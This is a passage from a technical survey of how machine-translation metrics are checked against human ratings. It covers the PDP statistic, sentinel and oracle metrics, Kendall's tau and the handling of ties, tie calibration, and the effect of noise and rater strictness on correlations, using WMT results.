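PDP also includes each difference in the other direction, such as B − A. Otherwise the signs of the differences, and therefore the result, would depend on the order in which the systems are listed. Including the reversed pairs doubles every sum in the fraction, and the factor of two cancels, so the calculation needs only six rows.

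All the differences then go into one list. The products add up to 1,644, the squared human differences to 1,052 and the squared metric differences to 2,624, so PDP = 1,644 / √(1,052 × 2,624) ≈ 0.99.

The within-segment correlations for the same data are −0.87 on segment 1 and 1.00 on segment 2, which average 0.07. The metric scores one minor error wrongly and two serious failures correctly. PDP reflects roughly that balance, while the within-segment average gives the two segments equal weight.

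When every segment has the same number of rated outputs, PDP can be computed as a single Pearson correlation over all outputs, after subtracting each segment's average human score from its human scores and its average metric score from its metric scores. PDP therefore contains only the part of the pooled correlation that comes from differences between systems on the same text, so how hard the texts are has no effect.

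PDP is undefined only if a metric gives the same score to all the outputs within each segment, and DiIanni and Deutsch set it to 0 in that case.

Score differences also make it possible to compare metrics that produce different kinds of output. *PEAR* (2026) introduces a metric that takes two translations and directly predicts which is better and by how much. To compare it with metrics that score one translation at a time, the paper subtracts those metrics' scores for each pair of systems and computes Pearson's r over the differences. PEAR correlated less with the top WMT 2024 metrics than other trained metrics and prompted language models did. The paper takes this as a sign that PEAR provides a distinct signal, but a low correlation between two metrics does not show which is closer to the human ratings.

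### The sentinel that reads only the translation

DiIanni and Deutsch had no correct ranking of metrics to test PDP against, so they tested it on the sentinels instead. The candidate sentinel is the hardest of the three to detect because its scores vary within a segment.

They compared PDP mainly with *acc-eq*, the share of same-segment output pairs on which metric and humans agree about which is better or that the two are tied. On the 2024 English–German data, the candidate sentinel's rank among 26 metrics was:

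| Statistic | Candidate sentinel's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| acc-eq | 0.517 | 6 |
| Pooled Pearson | 0.306 | 10 |
| Within-segment Pearson | 0.298 | 11 |
| PDP | 0.223 | 16 |

Under acc-eq, a metric that has no information about the meaning of the source text ranks ahead of COMET-22 and GEMBA-ESA, a prompted language model. Under PDP it ranks behind both but still ahead of YiSi-1, chrF and BLEU. On the Japanese–Chinese data it drops from 12th under acc-eq to 21st under PDP.

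For English–Spanish, the sentinel instead rises from tenth under acc-eq to seventh under PDP. DiIanni and Deutsch consider this result less reliable because so many of the Spanish translations had perfect human scores. Because of the ties, every metric's acc-eq falls between 0.680 and 0.689, so the sentinel's tenth place means little. But the ties are not a reason to dismiss its seventh place under PDP. When most outputs are perfect, nearly all the score differences involve the few flawed ones, and on this data the sentinel's PDP (0.229) is slightly higher than COMET-22's (0.227).

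The candidate sentinel remained competitive in WMT's 2025 evaluation, where the official segment-level statistic was a version of acc-eq. Lavie and colleagues report that its segment-level average over the 14 language pairs with references was 0.494, the 19th-highest of 45 entries. It scored higher than all twelve general-purpose language models that the organisers prompted as judges, the best of which was GPT-4.1 at 0.489.

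### Metrics that detect one kind of error

To find out why acc-eq is kinder to the candidate sentinel, DiIanni and Deutsch built *oracle metrics* from the human annotations. Each oracle covers one of the 23 MQM error categories. It deducts exactly the points that the human raters deducted for that category and ignores every other error, so it works like a perfect detector of, say, omissions. They then scored each oracle against the full human ratings. These are five of the oracles:

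| Error category | Errors | Average points per error | Total points | acc-eq (rank of 23) | PDP (rank of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 3,805 | 3.35 | 12,749 | 0.646 (1) | 0.600 (1) |
| Unnatural or awkward style | 1,996 | 1.81 | 3,620 | 0.558 (2) | 0.201 (8) |
| Punctuation | 1,884 | 0.14 | 262 | 0.526 (3) | 0.038 (15) |
| Omission | 187 | 4.10 | 767 | 0.450 (10) | 0.320 (3) |
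| Non-translation | 39 | 25.00 | 975 | 0.431 (16) | 0.459 (2) |

Across the 23 categories, the Spearman correlation between an oracle's result and the total points lost to its category is similar for both statistics, at 0.90 for acc-eq and 0.88 for PDP. The total is the number of errors multiplied by their average weight. PDP correlates more strongly with the average weight (0.74, against 0.30 for acc-eq), while acc-eq correlates more strongly with the number of errors (0.66, against 0.40 for PDP).

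Punctuation errors account for less than 1% of all the points that raters deducted, but a misplaced comma can rank one of two otherwise equal translations below the other. Under acc-eq, that pair counts as much as any other. The punctuation oracle scores 0.526, the same as MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE, the fourth-best real metric on the same data. DiIanni and Deutsch suggest that the candidate sentinel benefits in the same way, by catching many small fluency errors.

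The non-translation oracle also shows that PDP, like Pearson, is too sensitive to extreme scores. The oracle detects only 39 garbled outputs and treats everything else as perfect, yet its PDP is 0.459, higher than the 0.443 of XCOMET, the best real metric. Those 39 outputs account for about 3.5% of the deducted points. A garbled output deserves a heavy penalty, but a metric that can only detect gibberish is hardly better than XCOMET at judging translations.

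### Adding noise to perfect scores

Besides shifting whole segments, DiIanni and Deutsch damaged the human English–German scores in three other ways and measured how much each statistic fell. To put the four statistics on a common scale, they divided each fall by the difference between the statistic's values for a perfect metric and for one that draws its scores at random. A result of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the damaged scores do no better than random ones.

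When the researchers added a separate random amount to every score, PDP and pooled Pearson declined the least. Small noise often reverses the order of two nearly equal translations. Acc-eq counts each reversal in full, but a reversal barely affects a sum of large and small differences. The same two measures also declined the least when the researchers added a constant to all of one system's scores.

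PDP is robust to system bias, so it barely penalizes a metric that overrates one system, even though that metric will mislead anyone who uses it to choose between systems. DiIanni and Deutsch consider this acceptable because system-level statistics are meant to detect such bias. A high PDP therefore needs a system-level result beside it.

When the researchers replaced one randomly chosen score with an extreme value, the outlier distorted PDP and pooled Pearson most. The other two statistics limit the effect of any one score. In a data set of 376 segments, one bad score affects only one of the 376 within-segment coefficients, so it can lower their average by at most 2/376, or about 0.005. With 16 systems, it affects 15 of the 45,120 pairs used to calculate acc-eq. PDP has no such limit, and a large enough error in one score can reduce an otherwise perfect metric's PDP almost to zero.

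DiIanni and Deutsch argue that random noise is always present, whereas people can find outliers by inspecting the data and clip them, replacing any score beyond a set limit with the limit itself. Clipping is reasonable for a faulty metric score but harder to apply to the 39 garbled outputs, because their extreme scores are genuine and any limit would be a judgement about how bad a translation can get.

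PDP also assumes that raters spread their scores about equally widely. If one rater uses the whole scale and another stays between 80 and 100, the first rater's segments will dominate the pooled differences. However, on the 2023 English–German data, PDP ranked two later rounds of human annotation above every automatic metric, while acc-eq did not.

### Discriminative power and ranking consistency

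Researchers can also choose a coefficient by how useful it is for comparing metrics. In their 2024 comparison of twelve combinations of grouping and coefficient, Gao and colleagues measured two properties on 30 data sets from summarisation, translation, story generation, dialogue and data-to-text generation.

*Discriminative power* is a correlation measure's ability to separate one metric from another. For each pair of their 32 metrics, they computed the difference in correlation with the human ratings. They then randomly swapped the two metrics' scores, output by output, and recomputed the difference, repeating this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a larger difference than the real one. They averaged the p-values over all 496 pairs, and a lower average means greater discriminative power.

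*Ranking consistency* measures how stable the resulting ranking of metrics is. It is the average Kendall's τ between the metric rankings on two random halves of the segments, over 1,000 splits, and higher is better. Each cell below gives the average p-value, then the consistency.

| Grouping | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107 / 0.774 | 0.118 / 0.770 | 0.125 / 0.753 |
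| Within-segment | 0.128 / 0.768 | 0.150 / 0.738 | 0.149 / 0.739 |
| Within-system | 0.168 / 0.653 | 0.180 / 0.643 | 0.192 / 0.618 |
| System-level | 0.136 / 0.698 | 0.339 / 0.485 | 0.381 / 0.486 |

Pearson beats both rank coefficients in every row and on both measures. Rank coefficients discard the size of score differences, which matters most when there are few scores. The margin is small when thousands of scores go into one list, but very large at the system level, where each coefficient is computed from only 5 to 16 scores.

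Pooled Pearson ranks first on both measures. But neither measure tests whether a statistic rewards the right thing, so neither penalizes pooled Pearson for the source sentinel's success under pooling.

Pooling also no longer separates the most pairs of metrics on translation data. In their 2026 work on saving human ratings, Gao and colleagues counted how many pairs differed significantly under the Pearson version of each statistic on six WMT data sets. Of 2,821 pairs, within-segment Pearson separated 2,510 (89%), PDP 2,420 (86%), pooled Pearson 2,279 (81%) and within-system Pearson 2,174 (77%). They used a different permutation test from the 2024 study, which may account for part of the difference in results. The WMT sets also have 11 to 17 systems, while several of the 2024 study's data sets have only five or six, too few for a stable coefficient within each segment.

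The 2026 study also checked how closely a ranking based on a sample of segments matched the ranking on all of them. Pooled Pearson and PDP often gave slightly closer matches than the other statistics. PDP thus comes close to the best statistic on both checks without comparing translations of different texts.

The coefficients in the 2024 study also responded differently to averaging a language model judge's grades. A model that grades from 1 to 5 can give only five different scores, but averaging several of its grades produces finer ones. Gao and colleagues averaged between one and ten grades per output. As the number of grades increased, the correlation with human ratings rose steadily under Pearson and Spearman, except at the system level, and hardly changed under Kendall's τ. The choice of coefficient can therefore affect whether averaging appears to improve a judge.

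## Tied scores and how they are counted

Kendall's τ depends on the order of each pair of outputs, but a tied pair has no order. Ties are now common enough that the rule for counting them can change which metric ranks first.

Ties in human scores come mostly from good translations. Under MQM, two translations without marked errors tie at 0, and two with one minor error each usually tie at −1. Deutsch and colleagues found that in WMT's 2022 English–German data, 53% of pairs of translations of the same segment had equal MQM scores, and in 40% of all pairs both translations were error-free. Ties made up 42% of pairs for Chinese–English and 44% for English–Russian. Dividing each penalty by the translation's length lowered the English–Russian share only to 37%, because error-free translations still tie at 0.

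Metrics trained to output a decimal number almost never produce ties. On the same English–German pairs, COMET-22 gave equal scores to 1.3% and MetricX to 0.7%. Other metrics use only a few distinct scores. MaTESe, a trained metric that marks errors and adds up their penalties as MQM does, tied 71.9% of the pairs, and GPT-4 prompted for a quality score tied 69.6%. A rule that penalises ties too heavily or too lightly therefore favours one type of metric, regardless of how well it scores translations.

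### Variants of Kendall's τ

As before, C is the number of pairs that metric and humans put in the same order and D the number in opposite orders. Three more counts cover the ties: T_h for pairs that only the humans tie, T_m for pairs that only the metric ties, and T_hm for pairs that both tie. The five counts add up to n(n−1)/2. The three general-purpose versions of τ are

$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

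$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

$$\tau_c = \frac{2(C-D)}{n^2\,(k-1)/k}$$

τ_a divides by the number of all pairs, so it cannot reach 1 if there are any ties. Under the root of τ_b, one factor counts the pairs that the metric does not tie and the other counts the pairs that the humans do not tie. It reaches 1 when both tie exactly the same pairs and order the rest alike. In τ_c, k is the number of distinct human scores or distinct metric scores, whichever is smaller. (Deutsch and colleagues print τ_c without the factor of 2, which halves its value.)

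WMT's organisers used τ_b in 2021 and 2022. Before that they had written three versions of their own:

| Version | Formula | Years at WMT |
|---|---|---|
| τ_10 | (C − D − T_m) / (C + D + T_m) | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| τ_13 | (C − D) / (C + D) | 2013 |
| τ_14 | (C − D) / (C + D + T_m) | 2014–2016 |

All three versions of Kendall's τ leave out the pairs that the humans tied. If the metric ties a pair that the humans ranked, τ_10 counts it as a wrong order, τ_13 leaves it out, and τ_14 includes it in the total number of pairs but gives no credit for it.

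From 2017 to 2020, the organisers also left out near ties, keeping a pair only if its Direct Assessment scores were more than 25 points apart on the 100-point scale. Crowd workers had supplied most of those scores, and a small gap between two noisy averages is weak evidence of which translation is better. The rule made the remaining pairs more trustworthy but limited the test to the easier comparisons. Since no human ties remained, any tie in the metric's scores was a mistake.

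Deutsch and colleagues argue that expert MQM ratings removed the reason for this practice. If a professional translator finds no errors in either of two translations, the translations are probably about equally good, and a metric should get credit for recognising that, but none of the six versions of τ gives it any.

### Segments with no defined coefficient

Like Pearson's r, τ_b is undefined when the metric or the humans tie all the outputs of a segment, so such segments drop out of the average. A metric can therefore get a higher average correlation by tying all the outputs of a segment when it can't rank them reliably.

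Deutsch and colleagues divided MetricX's range of scores into a few equal-width buckets and replaced each score with its bucket number. Outputs with similar scores became tied, and in many of the harder segments every output had the same score, so those segments dropped out of the average. The average τ_b rose substantially, although the bucketed scores contain less information than the originals.

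The same effect distorted a comparison on the 2022 English–German data. MaTESe had a τ_b of 0.281 and MetricX 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 segments and MetricX's covered 1,133. On those 773 segments, MetricX scored 0.296. Counting an undefined coefficient as zero would remove this advantage, but it would also penalise a metric for correctly tying all the outputs of a segment whose translations are all flawless.

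τ_10 avoids most undefined values but is biased the other way. MaTESe's τ_10 was −0.459, which put it 16th of 18 entries. Breaking its ties at random raised the figure to about 0.15, because half of the pairs that had counted as errors now happened to be in the right order. COMET-22, which has few ties to break, gained only about 0.005.

### The acc-eq statistic

Deutsch and colleagues proposed counting agreement on ties in the same way as agreement on order:

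$$\text{acc-eq} = \frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

This share always has a value, so every segment counts for every metric.

Suppose the human scores for five translations of a segment, A to E, are 0, 0, 0, −1 and −5. Three of the ten pairs are ties. One metric gives all five translations the same score. Another ranks A, B and C above D, and D above E, but never gives two translations the same score. A third correctly ties A, B and C but ranks E above D.

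| Statistic | Same score for all | Right order, no ties | Right ties, D and E swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ_a | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| τ_b | undefined | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| τ_c | undefined | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| τ_10 | −1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| τ_13 | undefined | 1 | 0.71 |
| τ_14 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| acc-eq | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Every version of τ ranks the metric without ties above the one that swaps D and E, while acc-eq ranks them in the opposite order. The constant metric gets an acc-eq of 0.30 because it agrees with the humans on the three tied pairs.

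A score of 0.70 is too low for a metric that gets every order right and separates A, B and C by only tiny amounts. On the 2022 English–German data, plain acc-eq gave MetricX 0.325 and a constant metric 0.534. Trained metrics need some way to tie outputs for the comparison to be meaningful.

### Tie calibration

*Tie calibration* treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε (epsilon). The algorithm chooses the threshold separately for each metric:

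1. Compute the difference in metric score for every pair of outputs for the same segment, and sort the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest.
2. Start with ε = 0 and compute acc-eq.
3. Raise ε to the next difference in the list, which turns that pair into a tie, and recompute. The count of agreements rises by one if the humans also tied the pair and falls by one if the metric had ordered it correctly. It stays the same if the metric had ordered it wrongly.
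4. After the last pair, keep the ε that gave the highest acc-eq.

One threshold applies to all segments in the data set, and an asterisk marks the calibrated result, acc\*eq. With many outputs, a random tenth of the pairs gives nearly the same threshold as all of them.

Suppose the metric without ties scored translations A to E 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.40. The smallest difference is between A and B, and the largest is between A and E. *Precision* for ties is the share of pairs tied by the metric that the humans also tied, T_hm / (T_hm + T_m). *Recall* is the share of pairs tied by the humans that the metric also tied, T_hm / (T_hm + T_h).

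| Threshold ε | Pair that becomes a tie | acc-eq | Tie precision | Tie recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.7 | undefined | 0 |
| 0.01 | A and B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | B and C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | A and C | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.08 | C and D | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.10 | B and D | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.51 | all ten pairs now tied | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1 |

The algorithm picks 0.03, which gives the metric a perfect score. With this method, A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C, as in the row for 0.02.

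Precision and recall can also be computed for the order of pairs. Recall for order is C / (C + D + T_m), the share of human-ordered pairs that the metric orders the same way. The constant metric has a recall of 1 for ties and 0 for order, which makes it easy to detect. On the 2022 English–German data, COMET-22 was much better at recognising ties than at ordering the untied pairs at nearly every threshold, a difference that a single acc\*eq figure does not show.

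### What a metric scores without any information

If humans tied a share t of the pairs, a metric that ties every pair scores t. Calibration can always set the threshold high enough to tie every pair, so no calibrated metric can score below t.

The source sentinel gives every output of a segment the same score, so its acc\*eq equals the human tie share, t. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti et al., 2024) reports an acc\*eq of 0.240 for the source sentinel and a human tie share of 24% on the 2023 Chinese–English data.

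If t is the share of tied pairs, a metric that orders outputs at random and never ties them gets half of the untied pairs right on average, or (1 − t)/2 of all pairs. With t = 0.24 that is 0.38, and WMT's random baseline scored 0.381 on those data. Giving every output the same score does better than random ordering only when t is above one third. The table compares the better of these two baselines with real metrics on four data sets. The 2024 figures come from *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur et al., 2024).

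| Data | Human tie share | Score without information | BLEU | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English 2023 | 0.240 | 0.380 | 0.472 | 0.543 |
| English–German 2024 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.431 | 0.542 |
| Japanese–Chinese 2024 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.561 |
| English–Spanish 2024 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.689 |

On English–German, BLEU scores 0.002 higher than the sentinel, a metric that reads only the source text. BLEU's scores do correlate with the human ratings within segments, but a metric that ordered every pair would have to order 75% of the untied pairs correctly to match the sentinel's 0.429. A weak metric therefore scores higher by tying nearly every pair, and the result no longer reflects its slight ability to order them.

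English–Spanish is more extreme. Raters found so few errors that 68% of the pairs tie, and even a perfect ranking without ties would score only 0.320. The best metric scores 0.689, which is only 0.009 more than a metric would get by giving every translation the same score, although it is well above the 0.543 of the best metric on the 2023 Chinese–English data.

These ranges also affect WMT's official ranking, which in 2024 was the plain average of six results, one at system level and one at segment level for each of three language pairs. Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that results with different ranges may carry different weight. At segment level, the gap between the best and worst metrics is 0.126 on Japanese–Chinese and 0.009 on English–Spanish, so the Spanish segment-level result hardly influences the average.

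Ties can be even more common outside translation. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) uses tie calibration to compare metrics with human ratings on a short ordinal scale, and on average 55.7% of pairs are tied in the human ratings. A judge that gave every answer the same grade would therefore have an average accuracy of about 0.557, which is the baseline for other judges.

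### Calibrating on the test data

The algorithm chooses the tie threshold ε using the same human ratings that it then uses to score the metric. In most of machine learning, this would count as tuning on the test set. Deutsch and colleagues defend it by arguing that every metric gets the same treatment, and that ε is a hidden property of the metric on that data rather than something the metric should have predicted. They also cite a precedent in speech translation, where evaluators split the translated text into sentences in whatever way best fits the reference.

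Their results show why they did not reuse the threshold from an earlier year. For BLEURT-20, a trained metric, swapping the 2021 and 2022 thresholds changed the English–German accuracy by only about 2%. On Chinese–English the thresholds did not transfer, because humans had tied 23% of the pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022. The best threshold for 2021 was close to zero, which was far too small for 2022.

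Perrella and colleagues found that treating metrics equally does not make the comparison fair. They added a tiny random amount to every score from GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, whose scores are sums of error penalties. The noise was too small to reverse the order of two different scores, so it only broke ties at random. A fair test should rank the noisy versions no higher than the originals.

Researchers varied the share of human ties by repeatedly removing tied or untied pairs from the 2023 Chinese–English data, recalibrating every metric each time. When there were few human ties, the noisy versions of the metrics scored significantly higher than the originals. When there were none, noisy GEMBA-MQM ranked second among the metrics compared, while the original ranked second from last.

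The one-third rule explains the gain from adding noise. Let p be the share of a metric's tied pairs that the humans also tied. Keeping those ties gets p of them right, while breaking them at random gets (1 − p)/2 right, which is better if p is below one third. The original metric can only keep its ties. With a noisy metric, a threshold slightly larger than the noise restores the original ties, and a smaller one leaves them broken. For both GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, the best threshold was exactly 0 until human ties reached 39% of the pairs, while the best thresholds for continuous metrics kept changing.

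The advantage shrinks as human ties become more common, and when ties are very common the noisy versions score about the same as the originals. But the share of tied pairs is sometimes low, ranging from 15% to 53% across the WMT test sets that Perrella and colleagues examined.

Choosing the threshold on separate data does not solve the problem either. When the researchers calibrated it on a fifth of the segments and tested on the rest, the ranking of metrics depended on how similar the share of ties was in the two sets, and continuous metrics did worse when the shares differed a lot. They still prefer separate data, because the metric is then not fitted to the ties it is tested on. They also suggest fixing the threshold in advance, based on the smallest score difference that is meaningful, but did not test this.

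*Ties Matter* argued that acc\*eq has no systematic bias for or against ties, but conceded that there was no known way to prove it fairer than τ. The noise experiment is strong evidence that acc\*eq is biased. τ is still flawed too, because it gives no credit for a correct tie and can be undefined. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) goes back to leaving out the pairs that humans tied, and calls for more work on the question. Leaving out those pairs removes the need for a threshold, but it would discard two thirds of the pairs in the 2024 English–Spanish data.

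The change from MQM to ESA also affects ties, because ESA raters seldom give two outputs exactly the same score. Freitag and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason GEMBA-ESA, which regularly ties outputs, ranked much lower against ESA ratings than against MQM ratings. The explanation is doubtful because they were comparing system averages, which are extremely unlikely to tie, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) notes.

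Tied scores are a more plausible explanation at segment level. In 2025, when ESA supplied most of the human scores, Lavie and colleagues found that strong language models prompted as judges led the system-level ranking but did poorly on acc\*eq, where YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore filled the top three rank clusters. Judges that return only a few distinct grades would lose points on acc\*eq when human ties are rare. Ties cannot fully explain the result, because trained metrics with continuous scores also ranked below chrF.

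Contrastive ESA, the 2026 protocol, has only 21 possible scores because raters work in steps of 5, so exact human ties should become more common again. The PDP statistic that WMT adopted with it needs no threshold. It counts a human tie as a difference of zero and penalizes a metric very little for scoring the two outputs slightly differently.

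## Error and disagreement in the human ratings

Two translators often give the same output different scores, though every statistic so far is calculated as if the human score were correct. Under contrastive ESA, with three outputs on the screen, two raters differed by an average of 17 points out of 100. A metric's correlation with human ratings therefore depends on how noisy the ratings are as well as on how good the metric is.

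### How rating errors lower a correlation

Suppose each output has a true quality t, which we can think of as the average score from a very large panel of raters. One rater's score is then z = t + e, where e is that rater's error on that output. The *reliability* of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true quality:

$$\text{rel}_z = \frac{\text{Var}(t)}{\text{Var}(t) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

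If the errors are unrelated to true quality and to the metric's scores, they spread the ratings out without making them vary any more closely with the metric. The bottom of Pearson's formula grows and the top stays the same, so r falls. A metric's scores can contain random error too, for example when a language model grades the same text differently on two runs. Allowing for error on both sides gives the *attenuation* formula:

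$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{rel}_x \cdot \text{rel}_z}$$

Here r_true is the correlation that we would see if neither set of scores contained random error.

If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, and a second rater measures the same true quality with the same reliability, then r_true is 1 and the two raters correlate at √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50. A metric that measured true quality exactly would have a reliability of 1 and would correlate with the first rater at √(1 × 0.5) = 0.71. No metric can be expected to correlate more highly with these scores unless its errors resemble the first rater's.

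A metric can therefore correlate better with one rater than a second rater does, and still measure quality less accurately than the average of the two raters. Suppose a metric's scores correlate with true quality at 0.75 and a single rater's scores at 0.71. The metric's observed correlation with the first rater is 0.75 × 0.71 = 0.53, which is higher than the second rater's 0.50. But the average of the two raters' scores correlates with true quality at 0.82, which is higher than the metric's 0.75.

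Averaging k ratings of each output raises the reliability from rel to k·rel / (1 + (k − 1)·rel). For ratings that start at 0.5, the effect is:

| Ratings averaged | Reliability | Highest expected correlation for a metric | Observed correlation of the 0.75 metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

Random rating error multiplies every metric's correlation by the same factor, so on average it does not favour any metric, but it does shrink the gaps between them. Two metrics with true correlations of 0.80 and 0.70 would have correlations of 0.57 and 0.49 with a single rater's scores, and the smaller gap is harder to tell apart from chance.

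Reliability also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality. If raters' errors are independent and roughly normal, an average gap of 17 points between two ratings of the same output implies that a single rating's error has a standard deviation of about 15 points. With these raters, reliability is 900/1,125 = 0.80 if true quality has a standard deviation of 30 points across the outputs, but 0.20 if that standard deviation is 7.5 points.

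The formula is exact only for Pearson's r, although rating errors lower rank coefficients and acc-eq too. It also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, which is doubtful for MQM. The best possible MQM score is 0, so rating errors can only make a flawless translation's score worse.

### Crowd ratings and expert ratings

Some raters are more reliable than others. In 2018, researchers at Microsoft claimed that their Chinese–English system translated news as well as people did. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined the claim and found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations.

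Freitag and colleagues' study of WMT 2020 showed how this affects metrics by keeping the metrics' scores and changing only the human ratings. The original ratings, on a 0–100 scale, came from researchers and translators for English–German and from crowd workers for Chinese–English. The new ones were MQM ratings by professional translators, three per segment. The table gives the average Kendall's τ over the metrics submitted that year.

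| Level | Language pair | Original WMT ratings | Expert MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | English–German | 0.170 | 0.228 |
| Segment | Chinese–English | 0.159 | 0.298 |
| System | English–German | 0.436 | 0.637 |
| System | Chinese–English | 0.309 | 0.443 |

A general rise is what the attenuation formula predicts when the ratings get less noisy. But the order of the metrics at system level also changed completely, and random error is unlikely to explain all of that, because much of it cancels when scores are averaged over a test set. Some of the difference was probably bias. For Chinese–English, the crowd workers compared each output with a human reference, much as BLEU does. Simple baseline metrics, mostly based on word or character overlap, had an average system-level τ of 0.514 against those ratings, well above the 0.309 for all metrics. Against expert MQM they fell to 0.343, below the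 general average of 0.443. (With so few systems, neither baseline figure is statistically significant.)

Almost all the metrics also agreed with the experts better than the original human ratings did, at least at system level. This was an early case of metrics outperforming human raters, but most of the raters were not translators, and many segments had no usable rating.

Professionals do not agree closely on single outputs either. Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of professional translators score the same outputs from 0 to 6. The resulting system rankings mostly matched the MQM rankings, but the segment-level τ between the two sets of ratings was only about 0.5.

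WMT's metrics task used expert MQM ratings as its standard from 2021 to 2024. Comparing these with crowd workers' ratings is now mainly of historical interest, because the ESA and contrastive ESA campaigns that replaced MQM for most language pairs do not rely on untrained crowds in the same way.

### Strict and lenient raters

Rater error is partly systematic, because some raters are stricter than others on every output. How much this distorts the correlation depends on which outputs they rate.

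In the 2020 MQM study, six professionals rated each language pair. Each document went to three of them, and the organisers rotated through all 20 possible groups of three. The strictest Chinese–English rater deducted 6.27 points per segment on average and the most lenient 3.50. For English–German the range was narrower, from 1.69 to 2.45. The raters had roughly equal workloads, and each scored the outputs of all ten systems for every document they received, so most of this spread probably comes from differences between the raters.

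Suppose systems A, B and C translate two segments. Their true scores are 90, 80 and 70 on the first and 70, 60 and 50 on the second, and a metric reports exactly these numbers. One rater is accurate, and the other gives every output 20 points too few. We can divide the work in two ways:

| Strict rater's work | Human scores, segment 1 | Human scores, segment 2 | Pooled r | Within-segment r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
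| All of segment 1 | 70, 60, 50 | 70, 60, 50 | 0.63 | 1 |
| All of system A | 70, 80, 70 | 50, 60, 50 | 0.70 | 0 |

When one rater scores a whole segment, the rater's strictness shifts all its scores equally, so the within-segment correlation doesn't change. But the pooled correlation drops because the human scores no longer show that segment 2 is worse. When different raters score different systems, differences in their strictness change the order of the systems within each segment. The within-segment correlation falls sharply, while the differences between the texts still help maintain the pooled correlation.

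This is a good reason to give all translations of a segment to the same rater. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that MQM and ESA evaluations do this, and uses the same arrangement with eight translations per segment.

The usual correction for differing strictness is *normalisation*, which subtracts each rater's average from their scores and often divides by their standard deviation as well. It works only if the raters have seen outputs of similar quality. In the first row of the table, both raters have an average of 60, so subtracting it leaves the pooled r at 0.63. In the second row, subtracting the averages raises the within-segment r only from 0 to 0.5, because it also removes system A's real advantage.

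In WMT's 2020 ratings, the effect of normalising scores by rater depended on the language pair. The organisers published both raw and rater-normalised averages, and Freitag and colleagues list them beside the expert MQM scores. For Chinese–English, the Spearman correlation between the nine systems' raw averages and their expert ranking works out at −0.72, compared with −0.05 for the normalised averages. Normalisation removed a large distortion there, but the normalised averages still did not predict the expert ranking. For English–German, normalisation made almost no difference (0.41 raw, 0.43 normalised).

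Normalisation also cannot correct for raters who disagree about what counts as an error. In the English–German MQM data, one rater hardly ever used the category for awkward style, while another used it more than the rest and marked fewer accuracy errors. Two such raters can rank the same two translations in opposite orders, and rescaling their scores does not change that.

For WMT 2025, Lavie and colleagues left the human scores as they were because their statistics were based on ranking. For acc\*eq, this is safe as long as the same rater scored all the outputs for a segment.

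### Human raters ranked among the metrics

If we treat a second set of human ratings as a metric's output, we can rank people and metrics on one list. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) did this for seven test sets from WMT 2020 to 2024. They took one set of MQM ratings as the standard and scored the remaining human ratings with the same statistics they used for the metrics.

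They first had to ensure that no rater contributed to both sides, since people agree with themselves more than with others. In the English–German data from 2020, six raters had together given each output three ratings. They used an optimisation program to find the largest set of segments for which the six could be split into three separate groups, each covering every segment in the set. This left 681 of the 1,418 segments. A similar restriction left only 145 segments in the 2023 English–German data.

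The table gives acc\*eq as a percentage. The other protocols are the 0–6 scale for professionals, ESA, and a 0–100 slider with labelled quality levels.

| Test set | A leading metric | Repeated MQM ratings | Other human protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2020 | BLEURT-20: 51.7 | 58.9, 56.8 | 49.4, 47.0 |
| Chinese–English 2020 | BLEURT-0.2: 50.6 | 55.7, 52.8 | 46.8, 43.9 |
| English–German 2022 | MetricX-23: 59.3 | 61.1, 55.6 | 46.0 |
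| English–Chinese 2022 | MetricX-23: 48.4 | 47.6, 47.1 | 36.3 |
| English–German 2023 | MetricX-23-QE: 62.5 | 58.4, 57.7, 46.7 | 49.7, 46.8, 46.7 |
| Chinese–English 2023 | XCOMET: 54.6 | 52.9, 51.7 | 39.4 |
| English–Spanish 2024 | MetricX-24: 69.2 | none | 63.8 |

The repeated MQM ratings consistently ranked first only in 2020. From 2022 on, metrics often matched or beat them, and human ratings from other protocols did even worse. At system level, the human ratings did better, though they often shared a rank with the best metrics. Using a different set of human ratings as the standard did not change the general pattern.

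The 2023 English–German row also shows how much the scores depend on the raters. The MQM round from the study by Kocmi and colleagues that introduced ESA scored 46.7, which is 11 points below the other two MQM rounds and almost the same as the ESA ratings from that study. Two groups of professionals using the same protocol can evidently disagree as much as two groups using different ones, although 145 segments is a small sample.

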